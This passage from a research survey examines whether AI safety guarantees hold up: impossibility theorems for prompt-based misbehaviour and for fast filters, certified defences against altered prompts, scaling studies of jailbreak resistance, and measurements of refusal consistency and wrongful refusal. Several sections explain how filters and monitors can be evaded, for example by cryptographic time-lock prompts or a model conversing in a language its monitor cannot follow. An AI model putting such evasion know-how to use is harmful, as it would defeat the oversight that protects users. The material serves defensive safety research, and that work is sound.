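The paper's abstract describes the result as covering any behaviour with a finite probability, but the assumptions require more. If a model writes a rude sentence 1% of the time, at random, whatever came before, no prompt can raise that to 2%. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because it has no lasting rude component. Its chance of writing n rude sentences in a row is 0.01ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed α above zero fits. Real language models do pick up the tone and style of the text before them, which is part of what makes them useful. The assumption of a lasting component is plausible for them, but it is a claim about how models work, not a mathematical necessity.

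Some common precautions lengthen the prompt that the theorem requires but don't remove the problem. If the developer starts every conversation with a fixed text showing good behaviour, the required length grows in proportion to the length of that text. If the system generates n answers and returns the best one, the required length grows by log n / β, or about seven sentences for a thousand answers at β = 1. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a limit on prompt length could protect a model in theory. But with β = 1 and ε = 0.1, a limit of 1,000 sentences would rule out the theorem's prompt only if α were below about 10⁻⁴³³. In practice, then, a model that can read long documents lacks this protection.

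The theorem covers a model that users can influence only through prompts, but it doesn't cover a separate program that blocks some of the model's answers. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) examines such filters combined with training that makes harmful answers rarer without ruling them out. In its experiments, which included several model families and sizes, larger filter budgets reduced harmful answers to adversarial prompts but never eliminated them. These results apply only to the range tested, and a better filter might still block every harmful answer.

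### Filters that run faster than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if time-lock puzzles exist, filters can't always work. A time-lock puzzle is a message that a sender can lock quickly but that nobody can open without a set amount of computation. Cryptographers have several candidate designs but haven't proved that any of them is secure.

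Under the assumption, for any program that can write enough different innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a second program, about as fast as the first, whose prompts make that model give harmful answers. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the second program's prompts from the innocent ones.

Safety weakens here because the model has more computing power than the filter, and the gap widens if a developer gives more computation only to the model. If the filter's computation grows in step with the model's, the theorem no longer applies. Ball and colleagues object that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need aligning, and that a developer who had one could use it in place of the model. But a filter only has to allow or block a prompt, so its makers can train and test it for that one decision. Running it might double the cost of each answer,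 which some developers would accept.

If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, then under a weaker cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time filter can detect the harmful prompts, even one that runs for longer than the model. This result would matter if someone had tampered with the model in advance.

Ball and colleagues prove a limit on filtering a language model's answers. For every model, they construct a second one that has a similar running time and whose answers are harmful by a standard they also construct. No efficient filter can tell the two models' answers apart, even one that runs for longer than the models. But they choose the standard of harm so that the filter can't apply it, and they acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. They are concerned with less obvious cases, such as a complex business plan that saves money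 by subtly excluding certain customers, and they expect harm to become harder to judge as AI systems grow more powerful. The theorem doesn't establish that forecast, but if it is correct, greater capability would weaken output filters.

Ball and colleagues admit that their models are contrived, but argue that attackers have often exploited weaknesses that once looked artificial, such as the flaw that let thieves take more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that safety requires access to its architecture and parameters. But like the undecidability theorems, their proofs rule out only a method that works for every model, and don't show that access to the internals would be enough.

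### Certificates for altered prompts

Kumar and colleagues gave the first certificates against adversarial prompts in 2023, with a method called erase-and-check. It protects a safety filter against attackers who add tokens to a harmful prompt. In the simplest version, the attacker adds up to d tokens at the end. The method runs the filter on the full prompt and on each version with the last 1 to d tokens removed, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of these prompts is the original harmful one, so if the filter recognises the original, adding up to d tokens at the end cannot get it through.

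The certified accuracy is therefore at least the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts, which researchers can measure without running an attack. That accuracy was 92% when the language model Llama 2 served as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model. DistilBERT did better despite its size because Kumar and colleagues had trained it for this task, while they used Llama 2 without further training. They tested DistilBERT on only 120 harmful prompts, so its true miss rate could still be about 2.5%.

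A filter that flagged every prompt would also have a perfect certificate, so it matters how many safe prompts a filter accepts. With up to 20 deletions, the Llama 2 version accepted 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version 98%. These rates were measured, and the certificate doesn't guarantee them.

The number of times the filter must run depends on where the attacker may add tokens. Covering 20 tokens added at the end takes 21 runs. If the attacker can add tokens anywhere, the method must try every combination of deletions. For a 100-token prompt, that takes about 167,000 runs to cover three added tokens and 1.3 billion to cover six. The size of the chatbot behind the filter affects neither the certificate nor the number of runs. But the certificate applies only to how the filter classifies the prompt, and it doesn't cover rewording.

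Chen and colleagues certify a detector against replaced tokens by adapting randomised smoothing. One version hides each token with probability h, runs the detector on many such copies and averages its scores, where 1 means harmful. Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens. With probability hᵈ, all the replaced tokens are hidden, and the detector then sees the same text as it would have without the attack. If the average score was p before the attack, it is afterwards at least

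$$p - (1 - h^d)$$

If the detector's score starts at a perfect 1 and has to stay above 0.5, hiding 90% of the tokens certifies up to six replacements. Certifying 20 replacements would require hiding about 97% of the tokens and recognising harmful prompts from the remaining 3%. As with images, the detector's size doesn't enter the formula, but a detector that was better at recognising harmful prompts from so few tokens would get a stronger certificate, within the limits of the information those tokens contain.

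The certificates so far cover only a few changed tokens. When tokens were randomly replaced instead of hidden, a detector based on GPT-4o kept its verdict for up to 2.02 changed tokens on average. A detector based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached 6.41 when attackers could change tokens only in a region at the end. The settings differ, so these figures don't show which model is more robust. Chen and colleagues write that the same mathematics could certify a model's answers directly, but that this may remain difficult in practice.

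Other researchers limit the allowed changes to suit the structure of language. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, certify against synonym substitution, and discard randomly altered copies whose meaning has drifted to get tighter bounds with less computation. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) randomly removes parts of the user's message but leaves the developer's instructions intact, because the application depends on them. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) addresses attackers who tamper with the training data instead of the prompt, and its certificates extend to agents that call other programs.

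SmoothLLM is a defence that randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. Its original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed, which is rarely true. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested this assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models and found that attacks succeeded less often as more characters changed, but the success rate didn't drop to zero. In one fitted curve, it levelled off at 1.3%.

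Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack altered in this way succeeds with probability at most ε. In their example, an attack with at least six changed characters succeeds at most 5% of the time, and ten copies of the prompt are enough to certify a 95% chance of stopping it. But the 5% comes from measurements of known attacks. A new attack could still work after more changes, and the guarantee would then not hold. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that their figures may not apply to other attacks or models.

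### Conversations with many turns

Even a strong safety guarantee for one prompt weakens over a conversation. If a model has at least a 95% chance of staying safe in each turn, whatever happened in earlier turns, its guaranteed chance of staying safe throughout is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, for 10 turns and about 36% for 20. Liu and colleagues prove that this bound can't be improved without further assumptions. In their example, each turn independently has the same chance of staying safe, so the bound is exact.

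Dividing conversations into groups of similar states gives better bounds. The guarantee weakens only a little while a conversation stays within a safe group, and more when it moves between groups. The table shows lower bounds on the chance that an entire conversation stays safe when an attacker can change up to five characters of each message.

| Model | Parameters | 5 turns | 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
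| Vicuna | 7 billion | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 36% | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 40% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 44% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not given | 51% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | not given | 55% | 32% |

The more capable models have higher bounds, contrary to the expectation that guarantees weaken with capability. Size alone doesn't explain the order, since the smallest listed model has a higher bound than two models with more than twice as many parameters. Liu and colleagues attribute the ranking to better safety training, but the models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show the cause.

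These bounds are also less certain than the word "certified" implies. The theorem requires the worst case over all states and all allowed messages, but Liu and colleagues estimated key quantities from samples of 100. They also formed the groups from safe conversations, and acknowledge that an attacker may lead the model into states that none of those conversations reached. The certificate does not cover rewording, although the models stayed safe more often than the bounds require in tests with rewording attacks.

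Every model's bound falls as conversations get longer, and Llama 2's falls to 2% after 20 turns. Capability matters indirectly, because people give longer tasks to models that can handle them. If the guarantees for each turn multiply, a 90% guarantee over 1,000 turns requires about 99.99% per turn. A model with a better guarantee for each turn could therefore have a worse one for the whole task if its tasks are longer.

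### A bound that holds for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, avoid the problem of altered prompts by certifying answers instead. Their method, VALID, keeps a chatbot to its subject, such as medicine. It combines a large language model L with a small guide model G, trained only on text about that subject. The large model writes an answer y to the prompt x, and the system accepts it only if

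$$L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} G(y)$$

where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k is a setting that controls how strict the test is. The large model gets up to T attempts, after which the system declines to answer.

The proof is short. The large model writes y with probability L(y | x) on each attempt, and the system accepts it only if that probability is at most 2^(kN)·G(y). Over T attempts, the chance that the system returns y is therefore at most

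$$2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$$

The guide never receives the prompt, so this bound holds for every prompt, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The bound also doesn't depend on the large model, L, so the bound for each answer stays the same if a developer replaces L with a far more capable model.

Suppose k is 5 and the system makes one attempt. If the guide gives each token of a 20-token answer about tax fraud a probability of 0.01, the bound is (32 × 0.01)²⁰, or about one in eight billion. If the guide gives each token of a medical answer a probability of 0.2, the bound is more than 1, so the certificate doesn't restrict that answer.

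This doesn't contradict the theorem by Wolf and colleagues. Their result about picking the best of n answers assumes that the system always returns one of them, whereas VALID can return none.

The main drawback of a certificate is that the system wrongly rejects some answers. Emde and colleagues tested a model with 8 billion parameters and a guide with 184 million. They scored a medical question as correct only if the model chose the right answer and the system accepted the full text of that answer. The score was 73.4% without a certificate. It fell to 66.7% when they limited the probability of each off-topic answer in a test set to 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰. They suggest that a service with ten requests per second would need a limit of about 10⁻⁹ to give an unwanted answer no more than once a year.

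But that limit applies to one exact answer at a time. An answer with 34 places where either of two words would do has about 17 billion versions. If each version's probability were limited to 10⁻¹⁰, the limits would add up to more than 1, which guarantees nothing about the chance that the model gives one of those versions. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't add up the limits for all off-topic answers because there are too many to list.

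The guide also doesn't measure whether an answer suits the question. It gives "once a year" the same rating whether someone asks when a tax report is due or how often to shower, though the answer is good only for the first question. It often fails to distinguish a correct statement from its opposite, so a medical chatbot could pass the test while giving dangerous advice. Emde and colleagues describe the method as "shushing" a model rather than aligning it.

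The bound is useful because the guide assigns very low probability to off-topic text, and this works best for a narrow subject. A general-purpose assistant would need a guide trained on every subject it handles, including chemistry, computer security and medicine. That guide would probably assign much higher probability to many harmful answers, which would loosen the bounds on them. This loosening would come from the range of subjects, whatever the size of the large model.

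## Do larger models resist attacks better?

The certificates for language models cover only changes to a few tokens or a narrow subject. Most evidence about how well chatbots resist attacks comes from attacking them and counting the successes. These counts can refute a claim that a model is safe but can't prove it.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) shows how much these counts depend on the attacker's effort. The researchers trained a search model, which ranks passages by how well they match a query, to resist attackers who edit an irrelevant passage until it ranks first. When attackers were limited to 128 rounds of edits, the training appeared to cut their success rate from 72% to 9%. When they had up to 512 rounds and more alternatives in each round, they succeeded 99.7% of the time against the model without this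 training and 78% of the time against the model with it. A comparison between large and small models therefore holds only for the attacks and effort tested.

### Altered photographs

Among image classifiers, models with more parameters make fewer mistakes on altered photographs. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 classifiers with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters. They took the photographs that each model classified correctly, altered them in six kinds of ways, and counted how many the model then got wrong. For a model with p parameters, the average attack success rate, in percent, was roughly

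$$141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10} p$$

The line gives a rate of 42% at 25 million parameters and 21% at a billion, falling 13.4 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. It reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters, so the actual trend must flatten out somewhere.

The larger models had usually been trained on more images too. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, a tenfold increase in parameters improved the rate by 12.5 points, while a tenfold increase in images improved it by only half a point. Design and training also mattered. One classifier with 198 million parameters had a rate of 16.8%, while the formula predicts 30% for its size.

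However, most of these alterations were not attacks in the usual sense, because nobody searched for the ones most likely to fool a particular model. They included changes of colour, overlaid shapes, blurring, and drawings in place of photographs. The study mostly measures how well classifiers handle unusual images, which is arguably part of capability. As Carlini and colleagues noted, modern classifiers often fail almost completely when attackers search for the worst alteration, so size alone gives little protection.

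Larger networks seem to resist worst-case attacks better if they have been trained to withstand them. Zimmerli and colleagues cite a study in which larger networks were generally more robust to a standard set of such attacks on ImageNet. In another study, on CIFAR-10, robustness rose with network and dataset size but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fooled people.

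### Size without safety training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic study of language models on this question. It uses parameter count as a proxy for capability. It tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, which share a design and were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. It also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are newer and more capable.

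Howe and colleagues trained the models to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. They then ran automated attacks that added a short string of tokens to each text. They counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes didn't inflate the attack success rate.

The effect of model size depended on the task. When the Pythia models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, the attack succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. When the models judged which of two words was longer, size made no clear difference. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones resisted the attack somewhat better on film reviews but not on spam.

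The pattern was clearer for Qwen2.5 chat models, which had already had safety training. Howe and colleagues took harmful requests that the models had refused and used attacks to try to make them comply. The larger the model, the less often the attacks succeeded. The researchers think this is because larger models learn more from safety training. But the models' developer did that training, so this comparison alone can't separate its effect from that of size.

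Howe and colleagues also varied how much computation the attacker used. They fitted a relation between the attacker's compute κ and the success rate ρ:

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = c\,\kappa^{a}$$

The constants c and a depend on the model, the task and the attack. If a is 0.5, an attacker who succeeds 1% of the time can reach about 9% with a hundred times as much compute, and about 50% with ten thousand times as much. Larger models often had a smaller a when the researchers measured compute as a share of each model's original training compute, so extra compute helped the attacker less. But for any a above zero, the predicted success rate approaches 100% as compute grows. If the formula holds beyond the range they tested, a larger model can increase the compute an attack needs but can't rule attacks out.

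### What larger models learn from attacks

Developers don't usually release models without safety training, so Howe and colleagues also tested adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 altered texts to a collection, and trained the model on a mix of altered and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved.

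Larger models needed fewer rounds of training, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still used more computation overall, because each round requires more for a larger model. They may have needed fewer examples partly because they were sometimes more robust to begin with. In those cases, they kept their lead during training but didn't extend it.

Attacks that a model wasn't trained against are a harder test of its robustness. Howe and colleagues found that greater size helped extend the protection from training to a slightly different attack, but not to a very different one. They trained Pythia models against tokens added at the end of an email, then tested them with the tokens added nine tenths of the way through. The large models kept most of their robustness, while the small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning,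 the training didn't reliably protect models of any size.

In one test, training smaller models against a weak attack that added random tokens cut the success rate of a much stronger attack from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models benefited less from the same training. Howe and colleagues suspect that the training teaches simple tricks for spotting odd text, which help only models that have not already moved beyond them.

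### Attack and defence compute

An attacker and a defender can both buy more computation. To compare them, Howe and colleagues estimated how much compute A an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent D on adversarial training. In simplified form, the relation is

$$A = k\,D^{s}$$

If s is 1, doubling the defender's compute doubles the compute an attacker needs to keep the same success rate. Howe and colleagues found that s was below 1 for every model size they studied. Suppose s is 0.8 and both sides double their compute ten times. Each then uses 1,024 times as much as before, but the attacker needs only 256 times as much to keep the same success rate. Attacks therefore succeed more often as both sides add compute, and their success rate rises faster when the training didn't include that kind of attack.

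This result describes how fast each side's compute grows, but not which side uses more. The defender trains the model once, while A is the compute used to attack a single text. In one spam test on Pythia models, adversarial training used 0.001% of the original training compute and cut one attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%. The attacker, though, used a tenth as much compute as the defender on every email. An attacker sending thousands of emails would soon use more than the defender, unless one attack worked on many of them.

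As models grew, the attacker needed more compute relative to the defender's, even though s stayed below 1 for each model. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, sufficiently large models could take more compute to attack than to defend, the opposite of the decline many people expect. But they are extrapolating from models with at most 12 billion parameters, doing simple classification tasks, with a single type of defence.

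### An attack that works better on larger models

Reward models score a language model's answers during safety training, so a reward model that is easy to fool can reinforce bad behaviour. Tamber and colleagues attacked three reward models from one family, which probably had no adversarial training. Three of their four attacks edited a bad answer until it outscored a good one. The fourth inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and counted as a success if the score went up.

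| Parameters | Simple edits to letters and words | Token swaps | Natural-looking word swaps | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The unrelated sentence worked more than four times as often on the largest model as on the smallest. The middle-sized model resisted the other attacks best. Each rate comes from 300 attacked answers, so the differences between the smallest and largest models on those other attacks could be due to chance. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a larger model is not always harder to fool.

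Training made a much bigger difference than size. Tamber and colleagues built their own 3-billion-parameter reward model and trained it against several attacks at once. The inserted sentence's success rate fell from 2.33% to 0.03%, and the success rate of token swaps fell from 95% to 65%. Average accuracy on ordinary comparisons barely changed, going from 63.3% to 62.9%.

### Expert attacks on leading systems

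The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) provides more direct evidence on leading chatbots. The institute, a government body, had by then studied more than 30 leading systems. In every system whose safeguards it tested, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. The resulting answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The safeguards it tested therefore did not make such misuse impossible.

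Some systems have become much harder to jailbreak. The institute compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known technique to break the first, but over 7 hours and a new technique to break the second.

The institute found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better, though greater capability could have contributed to the newer model's resistance. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with the success rates of attacks collected in a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so benchmark scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute instead attributes robustness to the effort and resources that companies put into defences, such as safety training, programs that monitor conversations, and quick fixes for newly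 discovered jailbreaks.

Differences within a single model support this explanation. The UK AI Security Institute found that the same model could take much longer to break for biological misuse than for other harmful requests. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute, gave the times as 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other requests. General capability can't explain that gap, because the model is the same. Developers have put more work into protecting against biological misuse, although the institute adds that subjects with few harmless uses may also be easier to block.

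Greater capability can even help an attacker if the defences don't keep up. The institute gives the example of a model that understands a language its weaker monitor doesn't, which lets a user hold a conversation the monitor can't follow. The weakness comes from the gap in capability between the model and its monitor, as in Ball and colleagues' theorem about fast filters.

### Four models under the same attacks

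In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 that experts had helped to design. The harmful requests covered five areas: (1) chemical weapons, (2) biological weapons, (3) radiological and nuclear weapons, (4) explosive weapons, and (5) cyberattacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

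| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The zeros are encouraging, but they are "not a certificate of safety", as FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts it. The attacks came from a pool of more than 100 million possible combinations. If 0.3% of the pool, or more than 300,000 attacks, were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of those about 5% of the time. The pool also excluded attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can be more powerful.

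Timm and colleagues also tested earlier models from three of the companies, which gives a rough comparison between less and more capable versions. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or their successors, so the test was too easy to show whether the newer models were more robust. Grok 4.5 did better than Grok 4.3 on biological weapons, where the number of expert-guided universal jailbreaks fell from 10 to zero. In each of the other four areas, it had at least as many as Grok 4.3.

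According to the announcement, the strongest results came from more than a year of investment in layered defences. It also argues that developers of the weaker models could adopt methods already in use elsewhere. The experiment supports the claim that much better protection is possible at this level of capability, since two of the leading models had it. But the researchers didn't add or remove individual defences, so the results can't show which of them made the difference.

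### How capability might affect resistance

One explanation of these results is that capability neither helps nor hurts resistance, which depends instead on the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's findings fit this explanation well, and so does a ranking by the security company F5. In June 2026, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) listed Claude Haiku 4.5 first for security, with a score of 93.63, although its average performance score was only 31%. However, a weak correlation across companies could hide a real effect of capability if the companies differ in how much they spend on defence.

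Another possibility is that greater capability helps a model resist attacks only if the model is trained to use it that way. This would explain why Howe and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size alone, yet found that larger models needed fewer examples in adversarial training and coped better with a slightly different attack. It would also fit the institute's weak correlation, because some companies train their models harder than others to resist attacks. The main evidence against a strong version of this explanation is that adversarial training didn't widen the large models' lead. Of the explanations here, this one fits the controlled experiments best, but most of those experiments used small models on simple tasks.

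Capability may also help attackers as much as defenders. An attacker can use a stronger model to write attacks, and Davies stresses that attackers and defenders evolve together. If so, testing with a fixed set of attacks will make newer models look safer than they will be in use. Howe and colleagues varied the attacker's compute but didn't give the attacker a more capable assistant as the target grew, and FAR.AI used the same attacks on every model, so neither study tests this directly. The time the institute's experts needed to break a model rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, which is some evidence that defenders can improve faster than attackers, because the experts were free to invent new attacks. But this result comes from only two models and one type of misuse, and the experts still broke both models.

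## Do larger language models refuse more consistently?

People without expert skills can still ask a chatbot for something harmful, and ask again if it refuses. Whether that works depends on the model's refusal consistency, which is how often it makes the same decision when someone repeats, rewords or translates a harmful request.

Two models can have the same refusal rate, the average share of harmful requests that a model refuses, but differ in consistency. Suppose one model always refuses the same 90 out of 100 harmful requests and always answers the other 10, while another has a 90% probability of refusing any of the 100 each time. Both have a refusal rate of 90%. But if a user makes every request 20 times, the first model answers 10 of them, while the second answers about 88 at least once.

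Wrongful refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, matters too, because a model could be perfectly consistent by refusing everything.

### An early experiment with three sizes

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022), an Anthropic study, found that larger chatbots were harder to provoke into saying something harmful, but only if they were trained with human feedback. The study collected 38,961 attempts by 324 crowdworkers. The chatbots had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters and came in four types: a plain language model, one prompted with many examples of good behaviour, one that wrote 16 answers and kept the two least harmful, and one trained with human feedback.

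An automated scorer rated the worst reply in each conversation. By this measure, larger models trained with human feedback were harder to provoke into bad replies than smaller ones, while the other three types showed no trend with size.

The result is weaker than it looks, because the human feedback training had taught the models to maximise this scorer's ratings. The larger models may just have been better at getting high scores. The crowdworkers also rated their own success from 0 to 4, and Ganguli and colleagues found no clear trend with model size in those ratings. But human ratings have problems too, as three reviewers who judged whether attacks had succeeded had an agreement score of only 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

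### Repeats, rewordings and translations

More recent experiments measure consistency directly. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 harmful requests and ran each request 20 times. The runs used four temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks each token. Another language model sorted the responses into refusals, partial answers and full answers.

| Model | Parameters | Refusal rate | Requests with mixed decisions |
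|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 78.5% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 79.3% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 92.5% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 81.3% | 26.3% |

A high refusal rate is a poor guide to consistency. Gemma 3 refused least often but was the most consistent, and Qwen3 refused far more often than its predecessor, Qwen2.5, without being more consistent.

The largest model was the most consistent, but it also came from a different developer, so its size may not be the reason. Temperature had a bigger effect than the choice of model. Across five runs at each temperature, Llama 3.1 gave mixed decisions on 5.1% of requests at the lowest temperature and 23.6% at the highest. Some of the inconsistency in the table is also less serious than it looks. Counting partial answers as refusals lowers the average share of requests with mixed decisions from 24.9% to 11.4%. Larsen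 leaves open whether models with 70 billion parameters or more are more consistent.

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four models on 300 requests, from harmless to clearly harmful, each worded three ways. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were consistent across wordings on 87–89% of requests, and GPT-5.2 on 75%. Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, had the fewest mixed decisions (18 of the 300 requests), but Gondil attributes this to a strong bias towards refusing. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published the sizes of the other three models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

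In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) compared two sizes of Llama 2, but only on harmless requests. They assembled about 10,000 prompts that resemble risky ones, in groups with the same meaning. The 13-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 62.2% of them, and the 7-billion-parameter model refused 59.1%. They also scored how far each refusal conflicted with the model's acceptance of similar prompts. The conflict was severe for 50.1% of the larger model's refusals and 47.9% of the smaller one's.

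Mistral 7B scored 40.9% and Qwen3 8B scored 0.4% on the same measure, although both wrongly refused about 4.7% of the prompts. The measure is indirect because it depends on differences in the prompts' tokens and the probabilities that the model gives them, so it isn't a simple count of contradictory decisions.

Models can refuse harmful requests less reliably in some languages than in others. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes models that refused fewer harmful requests in languages with little training text, but still answered harmless ones. The models' internal activity often still differed between harmful and harmless requests, but this difference did not always lead to a refusal. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) compared three models in six languages and found that refusals held up well in Hindi and Marathi but became less reliable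 in Kannada and Gujarati. Neither paper separates the effect of model size from that of other differences between models.

There is therefore little direct evidence about the effect of size. Most of these experiments compare models from different families, and the only comparison between two sizes of the same model used harmless requests.

### Larger models that refuse less

There is more evidence on refusal rates, and it doesn't favour larger models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 200 harmful requests on 16 models, including two pairs that differed mainly in size.

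| Family | Smaller model | Refusal rate | Larger model | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 91.5% | 70 billion | 77.0% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 68.0% | 32 billion | 63.0% |

The Qwen3 difference is ten requests and could be due to chance, but the Llama difference is too large for that. The larger Llama model refused less often in 11 of 14 categories of harm, including violent crimes and weapons. Offering a safer alternative instead of doing what the user asked counted as refusing, so such offers don't explain the drop.

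The smaller Llama model may refuse more requests of every kind rather than recognise harm better, and the experiment included no harmless requests to check this. Each model answered each request only once, so these figures don't measure consistency.

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, found that parameter count had no effect on refusal. They gave 3,600 politically sensitive prompts to seven models. The two smallest, OLMo 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, refused 21% and 63% of them, while the five larger models refused between 20% and 39%. With only seven models from several developers, a moderate effect of size could go unnoticed. A higher refusal rate also isn't necessarily better, because refusing a political question may be censorship rather than safety.

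The most extensive of these audits covers both harmful and harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models and found almost no correlation between wrongful refusal and harmful compliance, meaning unsafe answers to harmful requests (r = −0.032). Models of similar size behaved very differently on one of the benchmarks:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
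|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen2.5 did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both, so a developer doesn't have to accept many wrongful refusals to prevent unsafe answers. The correlation was near zero, but with only 21 models, the true correlation could be moderately positive or negative.

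Al Hasan and Biswas also report that refusal behaviour was more stable within model families than between them, even across generations and sizes. They attribute this to safety training. The statistical support is weak because they compared only a few generations and the differences between families were not significant. But the large differences between models with 7 or 8 billion parameters show that size alone doesn't determine how a model refuses.

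### From one generation to the next

Developers' own tests provide some of the best counterexamples to the idea that safety declines with capability. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.1 reports that the model responded harmlessly to 98.76% of prohibited requests, up from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4, so the rate of harmful responses fell by more than half. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones.

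Other new models have done worse on some measures. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests, lists harmless-response rates of 99.27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 97.84% for the newer Claude Mythos Preview. This means harmful responses roughly tripled, from 0.73% to 2.16%. Nearly all of the increase came from questions about illegal drugs and other controlled substances. Wrongful refusals, however, fell from 0.71% to 0.06%. For the later Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic describes results broadly similar to those of earlier models, with some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

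*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested successive models from four developers on the same 726 adversarial prompts. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 less often than Claude Sonnet 3.5, and attacks succeeded more often on both newer models. The size of the increase is unclear, because the paper reports overall increases of 8 and 10 percentage points, but the separate rates it lists imply increases of about 20 points for GPT and at least 16 for Claude.

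Pixtral's larger successor refused slightly less often than the 12-billion-parameter model, but attacks on the larger model also succeeded less often. A model can respond safely without refusing, so fewer refusals don't always mean more harmful answers.

All these results are averages, and a better average need not mean better consistency. They also reflect changes in training as well as capability.

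### What happens after a thousand tries

Even a very consistent model can fail if people ask often enough. If each attempt has a probability p of producing a harmful answer, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Failure rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
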